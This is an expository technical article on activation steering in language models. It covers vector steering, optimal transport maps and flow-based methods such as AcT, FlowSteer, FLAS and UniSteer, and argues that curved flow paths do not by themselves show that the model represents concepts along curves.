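# What Learned Activation Transport Maps Can and Cannot Reveal About Concept Geometry

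## Activations, concepts and flows

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. The simplest technique adds one fixed vector to the activations. Some newer techniques learn a flow, which moves the activations to a new place in a series of small steps, often along a curved path. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) took the curvature in their flow as a sign that earlier assumptions about the geometry of a model's activation space are incomplete. Whether curvature is evidence of this depends on what is curved and what caused it to curve.

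### Steering by adding a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them, and the model predicts the next token from the top layer's vector for the last token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Jin and colleagues steered, has 36 layers. Each of its activations has 2,560 numbers and is therefore a point in a 2,560-dimensional space.

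To find out where a concept sits in that space, researchers run contrasting texts through the model. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions, such as one asking whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Two copies of the prompt differ only in their final letter, which stands for "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Over many such questions, the activations at that letter form two clouds of points. The researchers put questions about refusing requests to the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B and projected the resulting clouds onto the two directions of greatest variance. The clouds separated by behaviour quite suddenly, at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

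Write m_a for the mean of the source cloud and m_b for the mean of the target cloud. The difference of means is

d = m_b − m_a

and steering replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + αd

where the number α sets the strength. A vector used in this way is a steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a 2023 paper that helped to start this line of work, made its vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over whole datasets. They asked Llama 2 7B about eating only dessert at every meal. With twice the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) added, the model called this a great idea, and with twice the vector subtracted it warned about sugar and fat. The size of the effect varies a good deal. In the 13B chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept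 correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, while adding the sycophancy vector moved the equivalent figure from 0.63 to 0.60, the wrong way.

The method also works on much larger models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions to get a vector for each one. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

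A difference of means captures whatever differs between the two sets of texts, and the intended concept may be only part of that. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the things that tend to vary with the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues had the same problem, so they removed from their vectors the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. Flows learned from contrasting texts also have this problem, because the clouds of activations depend on the texts as well as the model.

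### Transport maps and couplings

Adding a vector moves every point in the source cloud by the same amount. If the target cloud is an exact copy of the source, the right shift makes them match. Otherwise, the shifted cloud lands near the target but has the wrong spread or shape. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, measured individual activation coordinates in Google's Gemma2-2B and found different standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences. They warn that a constant shift can push activations outside the range that occurred in training. This may partly explain the side effects of vector steering. For example, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that steering against unwanted traits after training made models less capable.

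Rodríguez and colleagues therefore treat steering as a problem of transport. A transport map is a function T that turns samples from a source distribution into samples from a target distribution. The idea goes back to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781, as *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) recounts, how to move a pile of sand into a ditch at the least cost. For two bell curves on a line, with means m_a and m_b and standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, one transport map is

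T(a) = m_b + (σ_b/σ_a)(a − m_a)

which stretches the source as well as shifting it. When the two spreads are equal the stretch disappears and T(a) = a + m_b − m_a, which is steering by the difference of means at full strength.

A four-point example illustrates the remaining definitions. Two source points are at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and two target points are at (3, 0) and (3, 1). One transport map sends each source point straight across. Another sends the lower source point to the upper target and the upper source point to the lower target. Both maps are valid because they send one source point to each target point.

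A coupling is a rule for pairing source points with target points, possibly at random. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) formally defines it as a joint distribution over pairs whose two marginals are the source and the target. Pairing points straight across and pairing them crosswise are both couplings. Choosing each point's target by coin toss is also a coupling, but no transport map corresponds to it, because a function must send each point to a single place.

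The average displacement from source to target is (3, 0) under all three couplings, because it always equals the target mean minus the source mean. The choice of pairing therefore doesn't affect a steering vector computed as a difference of means, but it may affect what a flow learns from paired examples.

### Velocity fields, paths and endpoint maps

A velocity field v assigns a direction and a speed of movement to every point z at every time t. A point that obeys it moves according to the flow equation

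dz/dt = v(z, t)

from t = 0 to t = 1. The route it takes is its path. The function from where each point starts to where it ends, ignoring the route, is the endpoint map. *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods* (2023) notes that the start and end of a flow from source to target themselves form a coupling, so a trained flow settles on a pairing of its own, whatever pairing went into the training.

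*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) presents the standard result that, for reasonably smooth fields, the velocity field determines the whole flow and the flow determines the velocity field. The whole flow gives the position of every point at every time, while the endpoint map gives only where each point finishes.

Because each point has a single velocity at each time, two paths can't meet at the same place and time and then part. Under the crosswise pairing, two points travelling in straight lines at constant speed would both be at (1.5, 0.5) at half time. No smooth velocity field can produce those paths, though the points could still trade places by curving around each other. *Distribution learning via neural differential equations* (2025) treats the general case, in which straight paths at constant speed are possible only if no two points travelling from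 x to T(x) meet in this way.

Flow matching is a common way to train a velocity field v. It draws a source point x₀ and a target point x₁ from a coupling, picks a random time t, and uses regression to fit v at the point (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁ to the displacement x₁ − x₀. Jin and colleagues also used a velocity field, but trained it on the text that the steered model should produce.

Running a trained flow takes a solver, a numerical procedure that turns the field into a path by finite steps. The simplest is Euler's method, one step of which is

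z(t + h) = z(t) + h · v(z(t), t)

Each Euler step evaluates the velocity at the current point and moves along it for a time h, and the next step repeats this from the new point. If the velocity is the same vector d at every point and time, one step of length α takes z to z + αd. Ordinary vector steering is therefore a flow with constant velocity. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of flows that control robots, states that a single Euler step is exact only if the flow is straight.

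### One endpoint map, two paths

Go back to the graph paper and take the constant field v = (3, 0). Every point slides three units to the right, in a straight line at constant speed. Now take

v(z, t) = (3, π cos πt)

Under this field, a point still moves right at speed 3, but it rises during the first half of the trip and falls during the second. At time t, its height is sin(πt) above where it started. It is one unit up at t = 1/2 and back at its original height at t = 1, three units to the right. Paths are straight under the first field and arched under this one, but both fields have the same endpoint map for every point in the plane. Multiplying the vertical velocity by ten would make the arches ten times as high without changing any endpoint.

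A field that rotates the plane through exactly one full circle between t = 0 and t = 1 has the same endpoint map as a field that is zero everywhere. In *Learning the Simplest Neural ODE*, Okamoto, Takeuchi and Sakemi (2025) use this rotational freedom to explain why an endpoint map does not determine the dynamics. They add that determining them also requires something else, such as observations at intermediate times or constraints on the form of the field.

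Training can also leave the choice of flow open. *How to Train Your Neural ODE* (Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) plots two flows that carry the same one-dimensional distribution to a standard bell curve. The particles travel in straight lines at constant speed in one flow, but change speed and wander in the other. Both flows maximise the training objective, which is the likelihood of the same samples, so the objective doesn't favour either.

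The arches also show how a solver can misplace the endpoint of a curved path. One Euler step from t = 0 uses only the initial velocity, (3, π), and leaves the point π units too high. With N steps the error is π/N, or about 0.31 for ten steps. A single Euler step is inaccurate here even though the flow's endpoint map is a shift that one vector addition would compute exactly.

### Concept geometry, and the inference from paths

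The linear representation hypothesis is about how the model itself arranges concepts. It holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, a wording that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces to 2022. The strong version covers all the features that a network uses, and the weak version covers some of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the name covers a family of distinct claims. The one that matters most for steering is the displacement claim, which is that changing a concept's value moves the activation along one fixed direction.

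Concept geometry is how the activations that express different values of a concept are arranged in activation space. Suppose someone studied formality by collecting activations from casual, neutral and formal prose. The three averages might lie on a line, or the neutral one might sit off to the side, so that the concept follows an arc. Yao and colleagues note that affine changes of coordinates, which stretch, shear, rotate or shift the whole space, keep points that lie on a line on a line, but can change angles and lengths. Whether a concept is straight or curved is therefore a more robust question than how sharply it curves, since the sharpness can change with the coordinates.

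Concept geometry is a property of the model and the texts used to probe it. An endpoint map describes where a steering method puts each activation, and a path is the route the activation takes to get there. These are easy to confuse, partly because some methods combine them deliberately. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, fits a curve γ to a concept, finds the position z on the curve that corresponds to an activation, and steers by adding γ(z + α) − γ(z). If the curve is a straight line, this reduces to adding a fixed vector. By design, the same curve represents the concept and guides the steering. A flow trained only to reach a good destination has no such built-in link between its path and the concept.

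The inference at issue supplies the link by argument. Jin and colleagues report that the paths of their flow bend and that "effective activation steering requires curved, multi-step, token-varying interventions", and they conclude that the geometric assumptions behind much earlier steering work are incomplete. They stop short of saying that any particular concept lies on a curve, but that is the natural next thought. Set out in full, it runs:

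1. The paths that learned flows take through activation space are curved.
2. Good steering needs that curvature.
3. Therefore the model's representation of the concept is curved.

Each premise needs examining separately, as does the inference from them to the conclusion. The second premise is ambiguous. It could mean that no single vector addition sends every activation to the right place, which is a claim about the endpoint map, or that the activations must follow a curved path to get there, which is a claim about the path. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model's next layer receives only the final activation, so the path can affect the generated text only through its endpoint.

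## The curved paths that have been reported

Learned transport maps were first used for activation steering in 2024, and the early ones moved activations in straight lines. One of these, Activation Transport (AcT), by Rodríguez and colleagues, learns a scale and a shift for each coordinate. Later methods used velocity fields. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlowSteer in February. In May, Jin and colleagues introduced FLAS (Flow-based Activation Steering), whose curved paths prompted the claim about geometry. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from May, describes a flow that starts from random noise.

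| Method | Source | Target | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcT | Activations from texts without the wanted property | Activations from texts with it | Least-squares fit between sorted values | A stretch and a shift for each coordinate |
| FlowSteer | Activations where the model doubts or changes course | Activations where it makes progress | Flow matching on pairs of activations | A new activation at each paragraph break |
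| FLAS | Activations from any prompt and response | No set of activations, only text that expresses a concept | Probability of that text | A new activation at every token |
| UniSteer | Random noise | Activations labelled with a description | Flow matching from noise to activations | An edited activation, by way of a partly noisy one |

### AcT

AcT needs two sets of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic sentences, with a few hundred in each. Rodríguez and colleagues average each activation coordinate over the tokens of a sentence, so every coordinate yields one list of source values and one list of target values. On a line, the cheapest way to turn one list into the other is to keep the order, sending the smallest source value to the smallest target value and so on upwards. They therefore sort both lists, write a⁽ⁱ⁾ and b⁽ⁱ⁾ for the i-th smallest values, and choose ω and β to minimise

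Σᵢ (b⁽ⁱ⁾ − ωa⁽ⁱ⁾ − β)²

The map for that coordinate is then T(a) = ωa + β. They fit the earliest layer, then run the model with that map in place before fitting the next layer, so that each map is fitted to activations the earlier maps have already changed.

Working one coordinate at a time keeps AcT's computation low and avoids estimating a transport map in thousands of dimensions at once, which would take far more data than a few hundred sentences. But it also means AcT can't change how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates rise and fall together in the source, but one rises as the other falls in the target. AcT can give both coordinates the right mean and spread and still leave the cloud of activations tilted the wrong way.

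AcT has no velocity field and learns no path. For partial steering, Rodríguez and colleagues use

(1 − λ)a + λT(a)

with λ between 0 and 1. As λ grows, the activation slides along the straight line from a to T(a). The line is straight because they chose this formula, and it would be straight however the model represented toxicity.

They tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to make language models produce toxic text. Full-strength AcT cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% in Llama3-8B. Steering by the difference of means, which is AcT without the stretch, did about as well, at 0.54% and 1.38%. The stretch mattered more when they steered Gemma2-2B towards seven arbitrary concepts. The concept appeared most often at λ ≈ 1 with the stretch, which matches the theoretical value for full transport, and at λ ≈ 2.5 without it. Flows offer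 non-linear maps and maps that treat the coordinates jointly, both of which Rodríguez and colleagues left to future work.

### FlowSteer

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and they often recheck steps that were already right. Li and colleagues set out to shorten these chains without losing accuracy. They used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B.

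The two sets of activations came from each model's chains of thought on training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, split into steps at the paragraph breaks. Keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" mark a step as reflection or a change of approach. The source set contains the activation at the break that ends each such step, and the target set comes from steps that continue the working. For the 1.5B model, 1,000 problems gave 54,796 pairs at layer 20.

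A moment of doubt in one solution has no obvious partner among the moments of progress, so Li and colleagues have to choose the pairs. They draw batches of 32 and pair the points within each batch to keep the total squared distance small. They then train a small network by flow matching, rescaling the data to keep training stable. During reasoning, a solver carries the activation at each paragraph break from t = 0 to t = 1, with an added push towards the target, and the model continues from the result.

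Li and colleagues mainly compare their method with SEAL, which adds the difference of means. Both methods used the same training activations and steered the same layer at the same tokens. The distance in the table below is maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarities within each of two samples with the similarities between them, and is close to zero when the distributions match. Li and colleagues multiplied it by 1,000 and used different settings for each model, so its values can be compared only within a model. Accuracy and token counts are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark.

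| Model | Steering | Distance to target | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 564.6 | 44.2% | 6,936 |
| 1.5B | SEAL (linear shift) | 386.2 | 56.5% | 5,341 |
| 1.5B | FlowSteer | 98.0 | 58.0% | 5,083 |
| 7B | None | 577.1 | 68.5% | 5,327 |
| 7B | SEAL (linear shift) | 517.0 | 73.1% | 4,605 |
| 7B | FlowSteer | 105.3 | 74.5% | 4,181 |
| 32B | None | 652.9 | 81.4% | 5,446 |
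| 32B | SEAL (linear shift) | 539.9 | 82.4% | 5,072 |
| 32B | FlowSteer | 60.4 | 87.1% | 4,922 |

The distances are good evidence about the endpoint map. A full-strength shift makes the two means coincide, so most of the remaining distance must come from differences in spread and shape, and the flow removes much of it. But the distances were computed on activations from MATH training problems, and the flow was also trained on activations from MATH training problems, so they can't be used to judge how close the match would be on new problems.

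Accuracy improved less than the distances might suggest. On the 1.5B model the linear shift raised accuracy by 12.3 points, and the flow added only 1.5 more, although it cut the remaining distance by three quarters. On the 32B model the flow gained 4.7 points over the shift, but much of that comes from AIME 2024, where the difference between 60.0% and 76.7% is five of 30 problems in a single run. The reduction in tokens is more consistent. Li and colleagues compared FlowSteer with its most accurate rival on the twelve combinations of model and benchmark where the two were within five points of each other, and FlowSteer used fewer tokens in ten of them (p ≈ 0.032).

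Li and colleagues describe the trajectories of flow matching as "generally curved" and present the ability to bend as an advantage over linear steering. This description is of flow matching in general. Their experiments measure where activations end up and what the model writes afterwards, but not the curvature of any path. FlowSteer is therefore evidence that a shift is a poor endpoint map for this task, but not evidence about whether activations need to follow a curve to get there.

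### FLAS

FLAS does not use target activations. The user describes a concept in words, such as "talk like a pirate", and a single trained network computes the velocity v(z, t, c) from the activation z, the time t and the concept description c. The flow starts at the unsteered activation h and runs until a stopping time T, and its endpoint replaces h. A larger T steers more strongly. Jin and colleagues approximate the flow with N Euler steps, each of length T/N. Their standard version takes three steps to T = 2.

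The network is about the size of one layer of the language model, with 97.6 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2-2B. It uses the language model's first two layers to turn the description into vectors, and combines these with the activation it is moving. It also takes the activations at earlier tokens as input, so two tokens with identical activations can have different velocities if the text before them differs. The field is therefore defined over a whole sequence rather than single activations.

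Each training example has a prompt, a response that expresses a concept, and a description of that concept. The network moves the activations at layer 20, and the frozen language model then runs its remaining layers and assigns a probability to each token of the response. The language-model loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. Training adjusts the velocity field to lower both this loss and a penalty that discourages different concepts from sharing a velocity. Jin and colleagues sample T between 0.5 and 2 during training so that one network learns a range of strengths.

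Unlike flow matching, this training uses no coupling and no target distribution. This affects how we can interpret the paths, because the loss depends on which text the final activations make likely, and many different activations could make the same text likely.

Jin and colleagues evaluated FLAS on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts described in plain language. The steered model answers everyday instructions, and GPT-4o-mini scores each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. In one example, the concept is numbers and their formatting, and the instruction asks how to look after a wooden table. The FLAS answer scored 1.5. It has numbered steps and includes advice to oil the table every three to six months and keep the relative humidity at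 30–50%. The answer from a model prompted to include the concept compared caring for the table to a number's "precise digits" and scored zero.

The important test uses concepts that the network never met in training. Jin and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |

HyperSteer is an earlier system in which a large network reads the description and produces a single steering vector. Jin and colleagues also ran AcT, fitting it separately for each concept on 72 texts that expressed the concept and 72 that didn't. AcT's best scores were 0.187 on the 2B model and 0.270 on the 9B model.

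FLAS beats prompting by 0.253 on the 2B model but by only 0.022 on the 9B model. When Jin and colleagues redrew their sample of 100 concepts from a pool of 500, using the 2B model, the sample's average score was usually within 0.038 of the pool's, a margin larger than the 9B lead. They also took the scores for prompting and HyperSteer from earlier papers, and chose their own unseen concepts because AxBench does not publish its list. These limitations are unlikely to explain the 2B lead. But the scores do not show that curvature caused it, because FLAS also differs from the other methods in its training, its network and its treatment of separate tokens. A one-step version of FLAS, whose path must be straight, still scored 0.837 on the 2B model.

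### What the FLAS measurements show

To see the paths in more detail, Jin and colleagues used a version of FLAS with ten steps instead of three. They steered towards 60 concepts on ten prompts each, recorded the activation after every step, averaged it over 40 generated tokens and subtracted the starting point. They then projected the results onto the directions in which the displacements varied most. In these plots, the paths for all the concepts start in the same direction, then bend sharply and end in separate regions.

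A projection of this kind can hide a bend but can't create one, because it always turns a straight line into another straight line or a point. Averaging over tokens, however, can create a bend. If two tokens both move in straight lines, but one moves mostly early and the other mostly late, their average can follow a curve. Jin and colleagues' second measurement avoids this problem because they made it on individual tokens.

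They computed the cosine between every pair of the ten velocities along each path, then averaged over 4,000 token paths at each of three stopping times. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so a straight path would give 1 for every pair. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps had cosines above 0.7 with one another, but the early steps had cosines below 0.25 with the late ones. A cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, so the paths of individual tokens bend a lot.

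Cosines leave out the lengths of the steps, which also affect how far a path strays from a straight line. Walking one mile east and then one mile north is 41% longer than the direct route, but walking one mile east and then ten miles north is only 9% longer, even though the turn is the same. To compare a FLAS path with the direct route, one would need to know how much of the total movement happens before the bend.

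The paths for different concepts all start in the same direction, and the concept makes a visible difference only later. This makes it harder to read a concept's geometry from its path, because if the bend traced the shape of a particular concept, we would expect the paths to bend differently from the start.

The case is better for the later part of the path. The velocity depends on the current time t and not on the stopping time T, so an exact path to T = 2 passes through the points where weaker steering would have stopped. With a few Euler steps this holds only roughly, because the step length depends on T. Training used stopping times from 0.5 upwards, so points beyond t = 0.5 were themselves endpoints for some training examples. Points before t = 0.5 were never training endpoints, and with ten steps to T = 2 these include the points reached by the first two steps.

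Jin and colleagues observe that, after the bend, T controls how far the activation moves in the concept's own direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the concept also became steadily more prominent up to T = 4, twice the largest value used in training. T therefore controls the concept's strength along the straighter part of the path. This fits well with the idea that a concept's strength increases along a fixed direction, although cosines of a little over 0.7 would allow some turning.

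*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* fits curves in image generators on which position is defined as the strength of the concept. A bend in such a curve therefore at least describes how activations change as the concept gets stronger, whereas the opening bend of a FLAS path does not.

For their remaining measurement, Jin and colleagues returned to the three-step version and compared the total displacements, from start to finish, of different tokens in the same text. The average cosine between displacements was 0.294, with a standard deviation of 0.133, whereas a fixed steering vector would give exactly 1. Tokens close together had more similar displacements than tokens far apart, and the displacements of prompt tokens were more similar to one another than to those of response tokens.

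The figure of 0.294 is evidence that FLAS departs sharply from the constant shift of ordinary vector steering, but it does not show whether the paths are straight or curved, because the calculation uses only the two ends of each path. AcT moves activations in straight lines, and its displacements would also differ between tokens, because its map moves each coordinate by (ω − 1)a + β, which depends on the starting value a.

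Jin and colleagues hedge their conclusion about geometry in their abstract, saying that earlier hypotheses "might be incomplete", and omit the "might" only in their closing section. They set out to relax the assumptions that steering is fixed, happens in one step and is the same at every position. These are assumptions about the intervention, and FLAS shows that an intervention without them can work very well.

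### Flows that start from noise

UniSteer's path runs from random noise to an activation, whereas FlowSteer's begins in one set of activations and ends near another. Shi and colleagues train UniSteer on about 270,000 examples, in which activations are paired with descriptions such as "Be helpful". The source point x₀ is Gaussian noise, the target point x₁ is a real activation, and flow matching fits a velocity field that depends on the description. The trained flow turns noise into activations that suit a given description.

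Editing an existing activation takes two stages. With edit strength λ, the solver first runs backwards from t = 1 to t = 1 − λ, conditioned on a description of the current behaviour, which moves the activation part of the way towards noise. It then runs forwards to t = 1, conditioned on a description of the desired behaviour. For personality traits, Shi and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and took 15 Euler steps backwards. For instructions with several constraints, such as including a particular phrase, they took only one backward step.

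Suppose the edit is meant to make a neutral answer sycophantic. The point halfway along the path is a neutral activation mixed with noise, and there is no reason to think of it as mildly sycophantic. The path's curve reflects how noise turns into activations under the two descriptions. If the two descriptions were identical and the solver exact, the forward leg would retrace the backward leg to its starting point, so the path would completely reverse direction even though the endpoint map left the activation unchanged.

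Shi and colleagues use this round trip to classify text. They run it once for each candidate label, using the same label in both directions, and pick the label for which the activation returns closest to its starting point. With exact integration, the activation would return to its starting point under every label, so the differences they measure must come from the solver's finite steps. The classifier still distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 85% accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B. Numerical error in these flows is evidently not just random noise, so some features of a computed path may come from the solver rather than the language model.

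UniSteer does well as a steering method. On a test that asks the model to act evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, it scored 77.67 out of 100 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 28.00 for the difference of means. On the 7B model the two scores were nearly equal, at 81.75 and 80.67. Shi and colleagues also compared UniSteer's total displacements with difference-of-means vectors. When the instructions required a response to start in a certain way, the displacements at the opening tokens aligned more closely with the vector for that requirement than those at later tokens did. The endpoints of a flow can apparently align with a simple direction even when the path between them passes through noise.

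*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that explicitly chooses a path between undesired and desired activations. The paper points out that the two distributions alone don't determine how activations should move between them. Of all the random motions that turn one distribution into the other, the method chooses the one closest to Brownian motion, or undirected random drift, on a sphere. It uses a sphere because activations at a given layer have similar lengths, with a standard deviation of between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean in the four models studied. Any path that stays on a sphere has to curve, since the straight line between two points on its surface cuts through the inside.

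## When two distributions determine a transport map

AcT and FlowSteer both learn from samples of a source and a target distribution of activations. Many transport maps connect the same two distributions, so even knowing both perfectly wouldn't determine where each activation should go. Choosing one map requires another rule, and the resulting map reflects that rule as well as the distributions.

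### Many maps between the same two distributions

In a standard Gaussian, the coordinates are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The distribution looks the same from every direction, so rotating the points about its centre moves nearly all of them but leaves the distribution unchanged. Every rotation is therefore a transport map from the standard Gaussian to itself. In the 2,560-dimensional activation space of Qwen3-4B, specifying a rotation takes 3,275,520 numbers, and samples from the two distributions contain no information about any of them.

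The same freedom exists between different distributions. For example, if the source is Gaussian, one can rotate it before applying any map that works. More generally, *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) shows that there are uncountably many transport maps between any two distributions with densities, meaning that their probability is spread through the space and not concentrated on points or thin surfaces.

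Take a standard Gaussian in the plane as the source. Let the target be a Gaussian with the same centre, in which each coordinate has variance 2.5 and the covariance between them is 1.5. Its cloud is a tilted ellipse, twice as long as it is wide. Each of these maps turns the source exactly into the target:

| Map | (x, y) goes to | (1, 0) goes to | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
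| Symmetric | (1.5x + 0.5y, 0.5x + 1.5y) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Match x first, then y | (1.58x, 0.95x + 1.26y) | (1.58, 0.95) | 1.31 |
| Match y first, then x | (1.26x + 0.95y, 1.58y) | (1.26, 0) | 1.31 |
| Quarter turn, then symmetric | (0.5x − 1.5y, 1.5x − 0.5y) | (0.5, 1.5) | 7.00 |

On a line, the obvious default is to keep the points in order. *Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Measure-Preserving Maps* (McCann, 1995) starts from this case, where the order-preserving map is unique as long as no single point has positive probability. AcT uses the same rule when it matches sorted values. Points in two or more dimensions have no natural order, and De Lara and Ganassali compare three rules that could replace the order-preserving one.

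A map is cyclically monotone if exchanging destinations within any group of points cannot reduce their total squared distance. In the table, only the symmetric map has this property. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map matches the first coordinate in order, then the second coordinate among points that share a value of the first, and so on. It depends on which coordinate comes first, so the table has two versions. A quantile-preserving map gives each point a multidimensional rank by carrying it to a reference distribution with a cyclically monotone map, then sends each source point to the target point of the same rank. A different reference generally produces a different map.

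In one dimension, all three rules reduce to keeping the order. They also agree if the coordinates are independent in the source, the target and the reference. AcT suits this case. In the example, AcT would multiply both coordinates by 1.58 and leave their covariance at zero.

### The Brenier–McCann theorem

The standard way to single out one map is a theorem that *Measuring Association on Topological Spaces Using Kernels and Geometric Graphs* (2020) calls the Brenier–McCann theorem. Suppose the source distribution has a density. Then:

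1. There is a convex function φ whose gradient ∇φ carries the source to the target.
2. No other gradient of a convex function does so, apart from ones that differ only on a set of source points with probability zero.
3. If both distributions have finite variance, ∇φ is also the only transport map, with the same exception, that minimises the average squared distance E‖X − T(X)‖².

This map is called the Brenier map. As *Point-identification in multivariate nonseparable triangular models* (2018) recounts, Yann Brenier proved the result in 1991 for distributions with finite variance, and McCann later showed that the first two parts hold without that condition.

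A convex function is bowl-shaped, and its gradient at a point gives the direction and steepness of the steepest climb there. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes such gradients as the higher-dimensional counterpart of increasing functions, because the slope of a convex function of one variable never falls. A linear map is the gradient of a convex function exactly when its matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Such a map can stretch or shrink space along perpendicular axes, but it can't rotate it. The symmetric map in the table is the gradient of 0.75x² + 0.5xy + 0.75y², and none of the other maps is the gradient of any function.

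According to *Statistical optimal transport*, the crucial assumption is that the source distribution has a density. Without one, there may be no transport map, because a map can't send one source point to two targets. There may also be more than one optimal map. For example, if the source points are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the target points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both ways of pairing them move each point by one unit, so both are optimal.

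Strictly speaking, activations don't have a density, because a language model can read only finitely many texts of a given length. The standard fix is to add a little random noise to the activations, but the theorem then applies to the smoothed distribution.

For two Gaussians the Brenier map has an exact formula, and Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, used it to edit the facts that language models state. Write m_s and m_t for the means of the source and target activations, and Σ_s and Σ_t for their covariance matrices. The map is

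T(h) = m_t + A(h − m_s)

where

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

If Σ_s is the identity matrix, A is the square root of Σ_t, which gives the symmetric map in the table. For non-Gaussian distributions, the formula still matches the means and covariances but may miss other differences in shape.

### Least cost and the model's own computation

The theorem would also give a unique Brenier map between the activations of two unrelated language models, provided their activations had the same number of coordinates. The map is unique because it is required to minimise squared distance, so its uniqueness isn't evidence that either model's computation minimises squared distance or relates the two sets of activations as the map does.

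SAKE illustrates the difference. For a fact such as who the US president is, Scialanga and colleagues collect source activations from a set of prompts about it. They get the target activations by running the same prompts after a passage of context that leads the model to give the new answer. Each prompt therefore has a pair of activations, one without the context and one with it. SAKE doesn't use this pairing to compute its map. The map depends only on the means and covariances of the two sets of activations, so shuffling the target activations among the prompts would not change it. The map may still send each activation close to its partner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

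In many other fields nobody can observe the pairing. A drug trial shows how outcomes are distributed among treated and untreated patients, but not how a particular untreated patient would have fared with the drug. De Lara and Ganassali study when a transport map can answer such counterfactual questions. They assume that an individual's outcome is g_c(u), where c is the value of the cause and u is everything else about the individual that affects the outcome. The counterfactual map from c to c′ recovers u from the outcome and then applies g_c′.

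Counterfactual maps of this form must be consistent with one another. If c is the style of a text, going from casual to neutral and then from neutral to formal must give the same result as going straight from casual to formal. Brenier maps can be inconsistent, because the product of two symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric. De Lara and Ganassali conclude that, with three or more values of c, there may be no causal model whose counterfactual maps are all Brenier maps. Knothe–Rosenblatt maps are always consistent, as are quantile-preserving maps with a fixed reference.

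Researchers can run a language model on both versions of a text, which gives them an advantage over those who run drug trials. They still have to decide what counts as the same text with only the concept changed.

### How the choice of inner product changes the map

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. The ordinary one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so it gives every coordinate equal weight. Squared distance and the Brenier map both depend on the choice of inner product.

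To see this in the planar example, stretch the second axis by a factor of 2, writing Y = 2y. The source now has variances 1 and 4. The target has variances 2.5 and 10, with covariance 3. The formula for Gaussians gives the least-cost map in these coordinates:

(x, Y) → (1.37x + 0.39Y, 0.39x + 1.57Y)

Replacing Y with 2y and halving the second output undoes the stretch:

(x, y) → (1.37x + 0.78y, 0.20x + 1.57y)

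This map also carries the original source exactly to the original target, but sends (1, 0) to (1.37, 0.20) instead of (1.5, 0.5). The symmetric map has the lower transport cost under ordinary distances (1.00 against 1.12), while the new map has the lower cost under the stretched distances (2.20 against 2.50). As the stretch grows, the optimal map approaches the one in the table that matches y first. De Lara and Ganassali cite a 2010 proof that this happens in general when some coordinates become weighted far more heavily than others.

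Activations have no natural units, so there is no obvious reason to prefer the ordinary inner product. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before fitting a Brenier map is equivalent to using a different inner product, and some researchers have proposed a "causal inner product" based on how a model's concepts vary. If a feature of a transport map depends on the choice of inner product, the two distributions alone don't determine it.

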